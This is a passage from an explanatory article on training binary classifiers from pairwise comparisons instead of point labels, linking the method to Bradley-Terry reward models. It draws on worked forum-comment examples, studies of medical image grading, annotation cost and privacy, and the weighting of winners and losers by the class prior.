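# Learning a classifier from pairwise comparisons, and its relation to reward models trained on human preferences

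## What does it mean to learn from comparisons instead of labels?

A binary classifier sorts examples into two classes, positive and negative, such as spam and not spam. People usually train one on examples that each have a *point label*, which marks that example as positive or negative. Learning from pairwise comparisons replaces point labels with *comparisons*, each of which marks one example in a pair, the *winner*, as more likely to be positive than the other, the *loser*. Both, one or neither of them may actually be positive.

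The same kind of data is also widely used to train chatbots. Developers ask people which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, and use the answers to train a *reward model*, which scores a language model's response to a prompt. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Much of the mathematics carries over, with "preferred" in place of "more likely to be positive", but some does not, because a classifier has to give a yes-or-no answer and a reward model usually doesn't.

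### Five comments under two kinds of supervision

Suppose the moderators of a forum want a model that flags offensive comments. Here are five invented comments, with numbers that the next few paragraphs explain.

| | Comment | Point label | Class posterior η(x) | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "People like you shouldn't be allowed to have children." | offensive | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| B | "Only an idiot would believe this." | offensive | 0.55 | 0.3 |
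| C | "Wow, did you work that out all by yourself?" | not offensive | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| D | "I don't think you read the article." | not offensive | 0.10 | −1.0 |
| E | "Thanks, that cleared it up for me." | not offensive | 0.05 | −2.5 |

With point labels, a labeller reads each comment in its thread and marks A and B as offensive and C, D and E as not offensive. With comparisons, the labeller sees pairs of comments and answers that A is more likely to be offensive than B, B than C, C than D, and D than E. The training file then holds four ordered pairs and no labels for individual comments.

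The pairs record that A is worse than B, which the labels do not. But they don't record where the line between offensive and harmless falls. Given only the order A, B, C, D, E, the line could go in any of six places, from above A to below E, and no comparison rules out any of them. A comment can also be worse than another without being offensive, as D is worse than E but both are harmless.

Hada and colleagues (2021) used comparisons to build *Ruddit*, a dataset of 6,000 English Reddit comments scored for offensiveness. They showed crowd workers four comments at a time and asked for the most and least offensive. Each answer orders five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the two middle comments unordered. Every comment appeared in eight sets, and six workers judged each set, so each comment received 48 judgements. A comment's score is the share of judgements that picked it as most offensive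 minus the share that picked it as least offensive, which gives a range from −1 to 1. "Don't worry, she's going to be fine" scored −0.75, a complaint about being downvoted scored −0.19, and a comment calling torture awesome scored 0.5. When Hada and colleagues randomly split the annotations into halves and scored the comments from each half separately, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.88.

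The order is therefore fairly reliable, but the scores don't determine where "offensive" begins. Each answer adds one to one comment's count and subtracts one from another's, so the scores average zero whether all of the comments are offensive or none are. Hada and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to whoever uses the scores, and suggest that different uses will need different thresholds.

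### The quantities in the example

The *class posterior* η(x) is the probability that example x is positive, given its features. Here the only features are the comment's words, and the same words can be a joke between friends or an attack on a stranger. For comment C, η is 0.40, meaning that 40% of postings with that wording are offensive. The particular posting in the table is one of those that are not.

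The *class prior* π+ is the share of positives in the population, and π- = 1 − π+ is the share of negatives. If the forum consists of these five wordings in equal numbers, π+ is the average of the five posteriors, 2.00 / 5 = 0.40, and π- is 0.60.

A *score*, g(x), is the real number a model assigns to an example. In the table, comment B has a score of 0.3. The *threshold* is the score above which the classifier labels an example positive. The model in the table flags A, B and C when the threshold is 0, but only A when it is 1.

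A *loss* ℓ measures how bad a score is, given the true label. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. At threshold 0, the loss is 1 for comment C and 0 for the other four. The sudden jump between 0 and 1 makes this loss hard to optimise, as *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) explains, so people train with a smooth substitute. A common one is the logistic loss, which is ln(1 + e^(−z)) for a positive example with score z and ln(1 + e^z) for a negative one. It is 0.13 for A, whose score is well on the correct side of the threshold, 0.55 for B, and 1.17 for C.

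The *classification risk* is the expected loss on correctly labelled examples from the population. Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, start from a way of writing it that splits the two classes apart:

R(g) = π+ × (expected loss on positives) + π- × (expected loss on negatives)

We can estimate the risk from the five labelled comments. The logistic loss averages 0.34 over A and B and 0.52 over C, D and E, so the estimated risk is 0.4 × 0.34 + 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.45. With the 0-1 loss, it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20, which corresponds to one mistake in five comments.

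The formula needs a set of positive examples and a set of negative examples, which comparisons don't directly provide. In the four pairs above, the winners are A, B, C and D, but half of them are harmless. The losers are B, C, D and E, but one of them is offensive. B, C and D are in both groups.

The *AUC*, or area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with half credit for a tie. Two positives and three negatives make six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly and gets B and C the wrong way round, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or, as Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*, on the class prior. If every harmless comment appeared three times, the share of positives would fall from 0.40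 to 0.18 and the mistakes at threshold 0 would rise from one in five to three in eleven, but the AUC would stay at 0.83.

### A decision, an ordering or a probability

Much of the confusion about comparisons comes from mixing up the different things people ask models to do. In *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability*, Narasimhan and Agarwal treat choosing a class, ranking examples, and estimating the class probability η(x) as separate problems, and ask when a solution to one yields a solution to another.

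A good probability model is enough to produce both an ordering and a classifier. Sorting the comments by η gives the best possible ordering, and flagging those with η above one half gives the best possible classifier when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. On the forum, that classifier flags the wordings of A and B. It still errs on 22% of postings, the lowest rate possible for a classifier that uses only the words, because 10% of the postings with A's wording and 45% of those with B's are harmless, and some with the other wordings in the table are harmful.

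The opposite direction requires extra data. Turning an ordering into a classifier requires choosing a threshold, and turning it into a probability model requires calibrating the scores, which means finding the increasing function that maps them onto probabilities. Narasimhan and Agarwal do both with a modest extra sample of point labels. A classifier's decisions alone are not enough, in general, to recover the probabilities.

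*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) defines a correct ordering as one where, for any two examples x and x′, the sign of g(x) − g(x′) matches the sign of η(x) − η(x′). This agreement between the order of the scores and the true order is called *order consistency*, and it doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Adding 10 to every score in the table keeps each pair of comments in the same order and leaves the AUC unchanged, but a classifier with its threshold at 0 then flags all five comments and gets three of them wrong. In document-classification experiments, *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) found that the same ranking function can perform drastically better or worse as a classifier, depending on the threshold.

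A classifier has to make a decision, such as whether a comment stays up or comes down. A reward model has to, at a minimum, order the responses to one prompt. The goal in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) is to predict which of two responses to a new prompt is preferable. Standard reward models also produce a probability, but it is the probability that one response beats another, not η(x), the probability that x has the positive label. The probability that one response beats another can be one half whether both are dreadful or both are excellent.

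### Comparisons among other weak supervision

*Weak supervision* is training data in which not every example has a correct label. *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Chiang and Sugiyama, 2023) fits fifteen varieties, including comparisons, into one framework. In positive-unlabelled learning, the forum has some comments known to be offensive and others that nobody has labelled. Unlabelled-unlabelled learning uses two unlabelled sets with different class priors, for example one from a politics board where 60% of comments are offensive and one from a gardening board where 10% are. It works as long as both shares and the class prior of the population are known. Similar-dissimilar learning uses pairs that a labeller has marked as same class or different class. In each case, the two averages in the risk formula can be rewritten in terms of the available data. This gives an *unbiased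 risk estimator*, a formula computed from weak supervision whose expected value equals the classification risk.

Like comparisons, same-or-different marks describe pairs, but they carry different information. *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* (Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) compares the standard estimators for the two. Swapping the two comments in a pair doesn't change the same-or-different estimate, because that estimator only adds up the pair's losses. The swap does change the comparison estimate, but the comparison estimator can't distinguish a pair of two offensive comments from a mixed pair.

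Feng and colleagues raise a practical objection to same-or-different marks: they are hard to give accurately if either example is about equally likely to be positive or negative. A little arithmetic bears this out. Two independently drawn examples with posteriors η and η′ belong to the same class with probability

ηη′ + (1 − η)(1 − η′).

If η is 0.5 for one comment, the probability that it shares a class with another is 0.5, whatever the other comment is. Comment B, at 0.55, comes close to this. It shares a class with A with probability 0.54 and with E with probability 0.46, so a labeller who sees only the words can do little better than chance on either pair. Yet B is clearly milder than A and nastier than E. Comparisons are hard when two comments lie close together, like B and C, but they are easy when a borderline comment is paired with a clear one, even though the same-or-different mark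 for that pair is nearly uninformative.

### Two lines of work

Psychologists and statisticians were using comparisons long before anyone trained a classifier on them. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described how to place things on a scale using only people's judgements of "more" or "less". His examples include lifted weights, handwriting specimens and opinions on disputed public issues. An observer who judges the same pair twice may answer differently, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure the distance between the two items. Two specimens are close together if an observer prefers one of them 55% of the time, and far apart if the figure is 99%. In the simplest version of the law, the distance is √2 times the normal deviate of the observed proportion (the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion below it). A specimen that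 wins 84% of the time is therefore about 1.4 units above its rival, where one unit is the spread of an observer's impressions of a single specimen. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, and Thurstone assigned it to one of the specimens.

Ernst Zermelo developed a closely related model for chess players at about the same time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it has carried their names since. Thurstone's model and the *Bradley-Terry model* both use a *link function* to turn a difference in scores into a probability of winning. Thurstone's link function comes from the normal curve, while the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function. In practice, the fitted results are usually very similar.

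In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces his interest in the method to taste testing, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire quickly. In an example from the 1952 work, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, with five comparisons for each pair of diets. One judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other preferred it in seven. When the two judges' results are combined, the diets win 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons each, which hides nearly all of the disagreement.

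Classic methods for learning from comparisons estimate one score for each compared item, such as a diet or a chess player. Reward models keep the Bradley-Terry model but compute the scores with a learned function. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a single function that takes in the prompt and the response and returns a score, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared. The zero point of the scores is still arbitrary, because only differences between scores affect the chance that one response beats another.

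Classification from comparisons alone is much more recent. Earlier researchers had combined comparisons with some point labels. Feng and colleagues believe they were the first to train a binary classifier using only comparisons, a setting they named *Pcomp classification*. They had in mind subjective tasks, where labellers apply different standards, and private matters, where asking for the true label may be illegal. Unlike Thurstone's scale, whose zero could be put anywhere, a classifier needs its cut-off in a particular place. To place it, their method relies on the class prior, which their experiments take as known.

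## Why ask which of two examples is more likely positive, rather than ask for the label?

Comparisons don't show where one class ends and the other begins, so anyone who collects them needs a reason to prefer them to point labels. Feng and colleagues give two reasons. When a question is subjective, people who disagree about what counts as positive may still agree about which of two examples is more positive. When it is private, a labeller may be free to compare two examples but not to disclose either label. Studies of eye doctors support much of the argument about subjectivity, at least for small training sets. The privacy argument is weaker, because a comparison can reveal the labels of the examples.

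### Different cut-offs, same order

Comments B (the plain insult) and C (the sarcastic remark) from the forum had class posteriors of 0.55 and 0.40. Suppose three moderators judge the comments identically but use different thresholds for flagging them.

| Moderator flags anything above | Label for B | Label for C | Which is more offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | offensive | offensive | B |
| 0.5 | offensive | not offensive | B |
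| 0.6 | not offensive | not offensive | B |

The moderators give three different sets of labels but the same comparison. In Feng and colleagues' version of the argument, each labeller has their own estimate of the probability that an example is positive, and labels it positive if that estimate is above one half. If x₁ is more likely to be positive than x₂, one labeller may put both above one half, another only x₁, and a third neither. Their labels are then (+,+), (+,−) and (−,−), but they all rank x₁ over x₂.

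If each comment goes to only one moderator, the training data mixes different moderators' standards, and two nearly identical comments can get opposite labels because different people read them. The obvious remedy is to collect several labels for each example and combine them, but Feng and colleagues object that not every example gets more than one labeller. This objection is about budgets, so it is weaker where there is money for extra labels.

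The argument also assumes that all labellers share one ordering. Write p_j(x) for the probability that labeller j would give example x. Then there has to be a single underlying quantity s(x), such as offensiveness, with

p_j(x) = h_j(s(x)),

where each h_j is an increasing function. Labellers may have different functions h_j, which is what makes some strict and others lenient, but they need the same s. A moderator who finds sarcasm more hurtful than a plain insult will put C above B, and no change of cut-off can reconcile that with the table.

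Feng and colleagues call the comparisons "unanimous and accurate", but unanimous comparisons are accurate only if s puts the examples in the same order as η. Moderators who all fail to recognise a coded slur will agree with each other and be wrong. On some questions, such as which of two chatbot responses is better, people often disagree about the order itself.

### Do doctors share an order?

Retinopathy of prematurity is a good place to test the assumption. In this disease, the retinal blood vessels of babies born early grow abnormally, which can cause blindness. Doctors grade photographs of the retina as normal, pre-plus or plus, by how abnormal the vessels look. *SmartPlus*, a study of automated grading, describes plus disease as an important criterion for deciding which babies need treatment. The abnormality is continuous, so the grades depend on where a doctor sets the two cutoffs between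 them.

In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues asked six experts, each with at least ten years of clinical experience with the disease, to classify 34 photographs and to compare them in pairs. The experts agreed poorly on the classes. Their weighted kappa averaged 0.27 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and near misses get partial credit. The researchers then turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking with the Elo method, best known for rating chess players. The experts' rankings correlated with one another at 0.84 on average, and never below 0.74.

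These are different statistics, and setting 0.27 beside 0.84 exaggerates the benefit of comparing. Kappa is lower when two experts use different cut-offs, even if they would put the photographs in the same order, whereas a correlation between rankings does not depend on cut-offs. A ranking also pools many comparisons, so a single mistake matters less. When Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues ranked the photographs by the average of the experts' class labels, the result had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from comparisons. Averaging the labels of enough experts therefore recovered most of the order.

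Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in a paper also titled *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, show more clearly that the cut-off can move. They had experts classify 34 photographs in 2016 and compared the results with classifications from 2007. With normal coded as 1, pre-plus as 2 and plus as 3, the average grade had risen for 30 of the 34 photographs. The later experts called fewer of them normal and more of them plus. Yet the two groups' severity rankings correlated at 0.94, so experts had lowered their threshold for the disease over nine years while still largely agreeing on which eyes looked worse. A classifier trained on the 2007 labels would have reproduced a threshold that experts no longer used.

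Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016), in another *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* paper, attribute the disagreement within a single group of experts to the same cause: different cut points for how much abnormality counts as pre-plus or plus. These findings all fit Feng and colleagues' account well. But Moleta and colleagues saw the stable order in class labels alone, without asking anyone to compare two photographs, so their result shows that the shared order exists but not that comparisons are the best way to collect it.

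Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Severity Ranking via Pairwise N-Hidden Comparison*, also claim that doctors disagree about the cut-offs between severity levels of glaucoma but strongly agree about which of two cases is worse. Their experiments don't test this claim, because their comparisons come from a visual-field test rather than from doctors. They call one photograph more severe if the eye had a lower score on the test. For pairs from different patients, their networks did only marginally better than chance unless they required a minimum gap between the scores. A single severity score may not fit everything that a photograph shows, even when the test clearly ranks one eye as worse.

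### Training on classes and on comparisons

If doctors agree more about order than about classes, comparisons should also make better training data. Hanif, Yıldız and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Improved Training Efficiency for Retinopathy of Prematurity Deep Learning Models Using Comparison* by training some networks on class labels and others on comparisons.

The study used two small sets of photographs. The i-ROP set contained 100 photographs (54 normal, 31 pre-plus and 15 plus). Thirteen experts labeled these by class, and five made more than 4,000 comparisons among them. The ICROP set contained 30 photographs (6 normal, 10 pre-plus and 14 plus), and the 34 members of an international committee both classified and compared them. For each pair, graders had to click on the more severe photograph, even if the two looked much alike.

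Both kinds of network began with the same image-recognition network, which took a black-and-white map of the blood vessels as input. The classification network predicted a class. The comparison network put two photographs through the same layers, gave each a severity score, and learned scores that made the graders' answers as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Hanif and colleagues used 5,561 other photographs to test how well all the networks separated normal from abnormal (pre-plus or plus), and plus from everything else. The reference diagnosis for each photograph combined the judgement of three graders with the diagnosis from an examination of the baby's eye.

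Each grader gives a photograph only one class label, but the photograph can appear in many comparisons. Hanif and colleagues therefore compared the networks twice, once with the same number of photographs for each kind of network and once with the same number of labels. They trained each network three times at each size, each time on a different random selection of photographs.

| Photographs from | Held equal | Training sizes | Normal vs abnormal | Plus vs the rest |
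|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-ROP | photographs | 8, 16, 24 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| ICROP | photographs | 3, 6 | comparisons better (P = 0.0006) | comparisons better (P = 0.04) |
| i-ROP | labels | 78, 156, 234, 312 | comparisons better (P = 0.003) | comparisons better (P = 0.009) |
| ICROP | labels | 70, 140, 204 | comparisons better (P = 0.003) | comparisons better (P = 0.02) |

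"Better" here means a higher AUC across all the sizes in the row. The evidence is less consistent at individual sizes. On i-ROP, for example, only the networks trained on 156 labels differed significantly. Hanif and colleagues plot the AUCs rather than list them, so the P values are better evidence of whether there was an advantage than of how large it was.

The advantage shrank as the training sets grew, and significant differences appeared mostly at the smaller sizes. By the largest sizes, both kinds of network had reached AUCs comparable with those of other medical imaging models, but the comparison networks had needed less training data to do so. Hanif and colleagues conclude that the method may matter only when data are scarce.

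Even the largest training set in the study had only 24 photographs. With three runs at each size, the researchers couldn't check the normality assumption behind their tests. Equal numbers of class labels and comparisons also don't necessarily provide equal amounts of information. The 312 class labels from i-ROP consist of 13 opinions on each of 24 photographs, and many of those opinions will repeat each other, whereas comparisons can be spread over many different pairs. Some of the benefit of comparisons may come from that variety rather than from their being more reliable.

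Using AUC also means that a badly placed cut-off doesn't affect the comparison networks' results. Hanif and colleagues turn a severity score into a class by cutting it at 0.5, although the two tasks need cut-offs at different points on the severity scale.

Comparisons can also supplement class labels, which still supply the cut-off. In earlier work, *Classification and comparison via neural networks*, Yıldız, Tian and colleagues (2019) trained networks on both together. Across several datasets, adding comparisons raised the AUC by up to 35% for predicting classes and up to 6% for predicting comparisons. With comparisons included, a network with 5.9 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.92 after training on only 80 images.

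Turning a few scores into many comparisons can help a model learn from a small dataset, even when people don't make the comparisons themselves. *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention* (Premananth, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) ranked 140 recorded interviews by the severity of the speaker's symptoms. For each pair of interviews, the researchers marked the one with the higher clinical score as the winner. These comparisons contain no information that the scores lack, so they can't be more reliable. With all the data, a regression model trained on the scores had a slightly higher rank correlation with the true severity than the model trained on comparisons, 0.688 against 0.677. With 80% of the data, the comparison model was ahead, 0.655 to 0.613. The comparison model also did better at every dataset size on a measure that gives more weight to the most severe cases.

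Class labels alone can be enough to learn a continuous score. In *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels in medical imaging*, Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 4,322 retinal photographs labelled only with the three standard grades, which in order are normal, pre-plus and plus. They checked the networks' continuous scores against an expert ranking of 100 other photographs. Networks that used the order of the grades matched the expert ranking better than networks that treated the grades as unrelated categories. Hoebel and colleagues found that such scores can recover much of the detail lost in the grades, for knee X-rays and mammograms as well as retinal photographs. A hospital that already has thousands of graded images may therefore have little need for comparisons.

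### Reliability, time and cost

Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues compared different kinds of statistics, and Hanif and colleagues had different numbers of experts for the two kinds of i-ROP label. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) matches the two methods more closely, although it uses ratings from 1 to 5 instead of yes-or-no labels. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, both rated and compared the same 150 paintings on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. The raters' use of the scale varied widely. One gave an average score of 2.30 and another 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

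The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But each expert made 612 comparisons per quality and only 50 ratings. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used the ratings to work out which painting each expert favoured in each of the 612 pairs, and measured agreement pair by pair. Agreement was still higher for comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance among several people) of 0.373, against 0.306 for ratings. All five experts gave the same answer on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 29% when the answer came from their ratings.

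This is good evidence that comparing removes some disagreement but that plenty remains. Differences in cut-off can't explain why the experts disagreed about 58% of pairs, although some of that disagreement was only over whether to call a tie. The experts also rated all the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, so they knew the paintings better when they compared them. But Zhao and colleagues gave the raters reference paintings for the levels of the scale, which should have made the ratings more consistent than usual. The gain from comparing was generally larger on the more subjective qualities, as we would expect from Feng and colleagues' argument.

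This gain required about 108 expert-hours of comparisons, against about 7 for the ratings, mainly because there were far more pairs than paintings. A single comparison took only a little longer than a rating, at about 42 seconds on average against 34. Zhao and colleagues point out that one expert's comparisons reproduce the full panel's ranking fairly well, with a correlation of 0.860, against 0.791 for one expert's ratings. But three experts' ratings reach 0.910 and take about 1.4 hours in all on average, while one expert's comparisons take about 7. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because three experts make up more of a panel of five than one does, and each method has its own panel ranking. Still, someone paying experts by the hour might do better to collect ratings from more of them.

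Comparisons can also take less time than ratings. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotions, used 35,639 comparisons to place 2,141 samples on emotional scales, or about 17 per sample. Having 15 people rate each sample would have taken about 33,540 rating sessions. Pilot timings suggested that a comparison takes about 60% as long as a rating session, so the comparisons would take about 64% of the total time needed for ratings. This estimate assumes that the alternative is 15 ratings per sample. Zhao and colleagues collected about 61 comparisons for each painting and quality, but only 5 ratings.

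Results on speed are mixed. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people took an average of 13.9 seconds to compare abstract paintings and 25.3 seconds to rate one. But comparisons didn't consistently improve agreement between raters. One rater's agreement with the others about the beauty of abstract paintings was 0.76 for comparisons and 0.41 for ratings, but some other raters agreed more when they gave ratings.

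In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge how well captions matched images. Comparisons took 9.5 seconds on average and ratings took 10.2. The researchers acknowledge that this is no significant advantage, although their abstract describes comparisons as faster. They suggest the gap is small because a pair has twice as much to read. Any two people agreed on 95% of comparisons between different images and 90% of comparisons between captions for the same image. When the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, leaving out ties, agreement was 85%.

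But each task had only ten questions, and most of the pairs were easy. When the captions described different images, the better one scored an average of 2.57 points higher on a five-point scale. For captions of the same image, the gap was 1.16 points and agreement fell. A study that picks pairs far apart in quality will make comparing look reliable. Ratings also worked just as well for training, since a model trained on them ranked new captions with a Kendall correlation of 0.812, compared with 0.804 for one trained on comparisons.

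Whether to ask for comparisons or labels also depends on what the judgements are for. *Scalable quality control on processing of large diffusion-weighted and structural magnetic resonance imaging datasets* cites a study by Hoeijmakers and colleagues in which people judging image quality agreed more when they compared pairs than when they used rating scales. It nevertheless uses the labels "yes", "maybe" and "no" for checking brain scans, because the purpose is to find scans whose processing has failed, not to grade them.

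### What a comparison gives away

Feng and colleagues also argue that comparisons could be easier to collect on sensitive matters. Suppose a clinic wants help training a classifier for a stigmatised condition. It won't reveal who has the condition, but it will say which of two patients is more likely to have it.

In Feng and colleagues' model of how comparisons arise, if half of all patients have the condition, a single comparison raises the winner's probability of having it from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the loser's to 1/3. The model assumes that someone draws two examples at random and a labeller looks at their true labels. The labeller keeps the ordered pair, winner first, if the labels are (+,+), (+,−) or (−,−), and discards it if they are (−,+), because then only the loser is positive. When half of all patients have the condition, the three allowed combinations are equally likely, and the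 winner is positive in two of them and the loser in one.

Feng and colleagues also mention that the labeller could swap the examples in a (−,+) pair instead of dropping the pair. This makes (+,−) twice as common as either of the other combinations, so the winner is positive 75% of the time.

Survey researchers can deliberately design a question so that the answer reveals only this much about a person. In *randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, chance decides whether a person answers truthfully. For example, each patient secretly rolls a die, tells the truth on a roll of 1 to 4, and lies on a 5 or 6. If half of the patients have the condition, someone who answers "yes" has it with probability 2/3, the same probability that the winner of a comparison is positive.

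Randomised response, however, protects a patient with a die roll that nobody else saw, whereas the winner of a comparison is protected by uncertainty about the loser's label, which somebody may know.

| What an observer knows about the loser | Probability that the winner is positive |
|---|---|
| nothing | 2/3 |
| the loser is negative | 1/2 |
| the loser is positive | 1 |

If the loser is positive, the winner must be positive too, because (+,+) is the only allowed combination. Likewise, anyone who loses to a known negative must be negative. These deductions can be chained. If Ana beats Ben and Ben beats Carl, a newspaper report that Carl has the condition reveals that Ana and Ben have it too.

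The winner over a known positive is certain to be positive only if the labeller works from the true labels. A labeller who goes by the class posterior η(x) reveals less. If η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winner of a random pair is still positive with probability 2/3, the average of the larger of two such values. But the winner over a known positive is positive with probability only 3/4, because some positives have a low η. Even a perfect ordering by η reveals no more about the labels than the features could.

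A comparison also provides little information about a patient's label when the condition is rare. If only 1% of patients have it, then under Feng and colleagues' model, being judged the more likely of two patients to have it raises a patient's probability only from 1% to 1.01%. But if the other patient is known to have the condition, the patient judged more likely must have it too.

Comparing an example repeatedly gives stronger evidence of its label. If the two classes are equally common and each comparison is with a new random example, every win doubles the odds that an example is positive and every loss halves them. Three wins in a row bring the odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%, and ten more wins than losses bring them to 1,024 to 1. A positive example wins two comparisons in three on average, so it typically has that lead after 30 comparisons. In Zhao and colleagues' design, each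 painting appeared in about 24 of the pairs that an expert compared. A medical dataset with that many comparisons per patient, made from the true labels, would do little to hide those labels.

Feng and colleagues assume that the labeller has access to the true labels. Comparisons therefore hide the labels from whoever trains the classifier, but not from the labeller. Two patients can't compare themselves without at least one of them learning something about the other, so in practice the labeller would be someone like a doctor who already knows both diagnoses.

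A doctor who can be trusted with the diagnoses can also roll the die and give randomised responses instead of comparing patients. With equal classes, a third of the winners don't have the condition, and neither do a third of the patients marked "yes" by randomised response, so the labels have the same error rate either way. Randomised response also lets the person training the classifier estimate the class prior. If 40% of patients are positive, about 46.7% of answers will be "yes" (two thirds of 40% plus one third of 60%), and the trainer can work backwards from that figure. The proportion of winners can't be used this way, because every comparison produces one winner and one loser, however common the condition is.

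### Noise with a guarantee

*Differential privacy* measures this kind of protection. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record never changes the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. In *label differential privacy*, only the label in the record changes, and the features are treated as public. This suits a setting like Feng and colleagues', where the trainer sees the features of both examples.

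Randomised response with the die satisfies this with ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, because a positive patient says "yes" with probability 2/3 and a negative one with probability 1/3, a factor of two. The bound holds whatever an observer knows about other patients. Answering again with a fresh roll reveals more, just as further comparisons do, but the total privacy loss is easy to limit in advance because it is at most kε for k answers.

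An exact comparison does not satisfy label differential privacy for any finite ε. Suppose both examples are positive and one is chosen as the winner. If the winner's label changes to negative, the probability of that result drops from a nonzero value to zero, and no finite factor can bound that change.

Adding noise repairs this. A labeller can reverse each answer with a known probability q before passing it on, which gives ε = ln((1 − q)/q) for that answer. The trainer allows for the reversals. If the Bradley-Terry model gives a a probability p of beating b, the reported probability is

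(1 − q)p + q(1 − p).

With q = 1/3, this can only range from one third to two thirds. For closely matched pairs, the trainer needs about nine times as many comparisons for the same precision. Alternatively, a trusted trainer can collect exact comparisons and add noise during training, so that the finished model reveals little about any one record.

Reversing answers at random directly protects the answer to each comparison. In preference data for a reward model, that answer is usually the sensitive part, such as which of two political arguments a rater preferred. In Feng and colleagues' private case, the sensitive part is a patient's label, which can affect every comparison the patient appears in. If a patient appears in five comparisons and the labeller reverses each answer with probability 1/3, changing that patient's label could change the probability of the results by a factor of up to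 2⁵ = 32. A guarantee for each comparison is therefore much weaker than the same guarantee for each patient.

Feng and colleagues describe private labelling in general terms and name no organisation that collects comparisons for this reason. The doctors, painting specialists and caption raters made comparisons for consistency or cost, not secrecy. Premananth and colleagues cite privacy constraints as a reason large medical datasets are scarce, but they derived their comparisons from a full clinical score for every interview. None of this work reports a real deployment where a private classifier learned from comparisons alone.

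## How can a classifier be trained from comparisons alone?

A comparison gives neither example a label, so the trainer can't tell which winners are positive. Feng and colleagues treat all the winners as one group and all the losers as another. Positives are more common among the winners, and the class prior determines how much more common. A trainer who knows the prior can weight the losses on the two groups to cancel out, on average, the effect of negatives among the winners and positives among the losers.

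### What the two groups contain

In Feng and colleagues' model, the labeller sees the true labels of two randomly drawn examples and discards the pair if only the second is positive. Otherwise, the first example is the winner.

| True labels (first, second) | Probability | If π+ = 0.5 | If π+ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+,+) kept | π+² | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| (+,−) kept | π+π- | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| (−,−) kept | π-² | 0.25 | 0.64 |
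| (−,+) discarded | π+π- | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The labeller keeps a share 1 − π+π- of the pairs. The winner is positive in the first two rows, whose probabilities add up to π+, and the loser is positive only in the first row. Among the kept pairs, therefore,

share of winners that are positive = π+ / (1 − π+π-)

share of losers that are positive = π+² / (1 − π+π-).

When the two classes are equally common, the shares of positives among winners and losers are 2/3 and 1/3, as before. When π+ = 0.2, they are about 0.24 and 0.05, so about three quarters of the winners are negative.

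All of the information comes from discarding pairs. Before any are discarded, the first and second examples are interchangeable, and both groups have the same share of positives as the population. When both examples in a pair have the same label, their order is the order in which they were drawn. The model therefore gives two offensive comments an equal chance of winning, even if one is far worse than the other.

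Labelling every winner positive and every loser negative, then training as usual, is an obvious shortcut, but it was the worst method in nearly all of the tests by Feng and colleagues. With enough data, the resulting classifier flags examples that are more common among winners than among losers. Under this model, those are the examples with η(x) above π+. For example, if a fifth of comments are offensive, it flags a comment with a 25% chance of being offensive. Feng and colleagues note that the shortcut minimises the balanced error, the average of the error rates on positives and on negatives. This matches ordinary error only when the classes are equally common.

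### Recovering the classes by subtraction

Suppose the classes are equally common and the labeller has kept 3,000 pairs. The winners then contain 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and the losers contain 1,000 positives and 2,000 negatives. The individual examples are unlabelled, but the trainer can count each winner as 1 and each loser as −1/2. The positives then add up to 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 and the negatives to 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, so the weighted collection behaves like a set of 1,500 positives.

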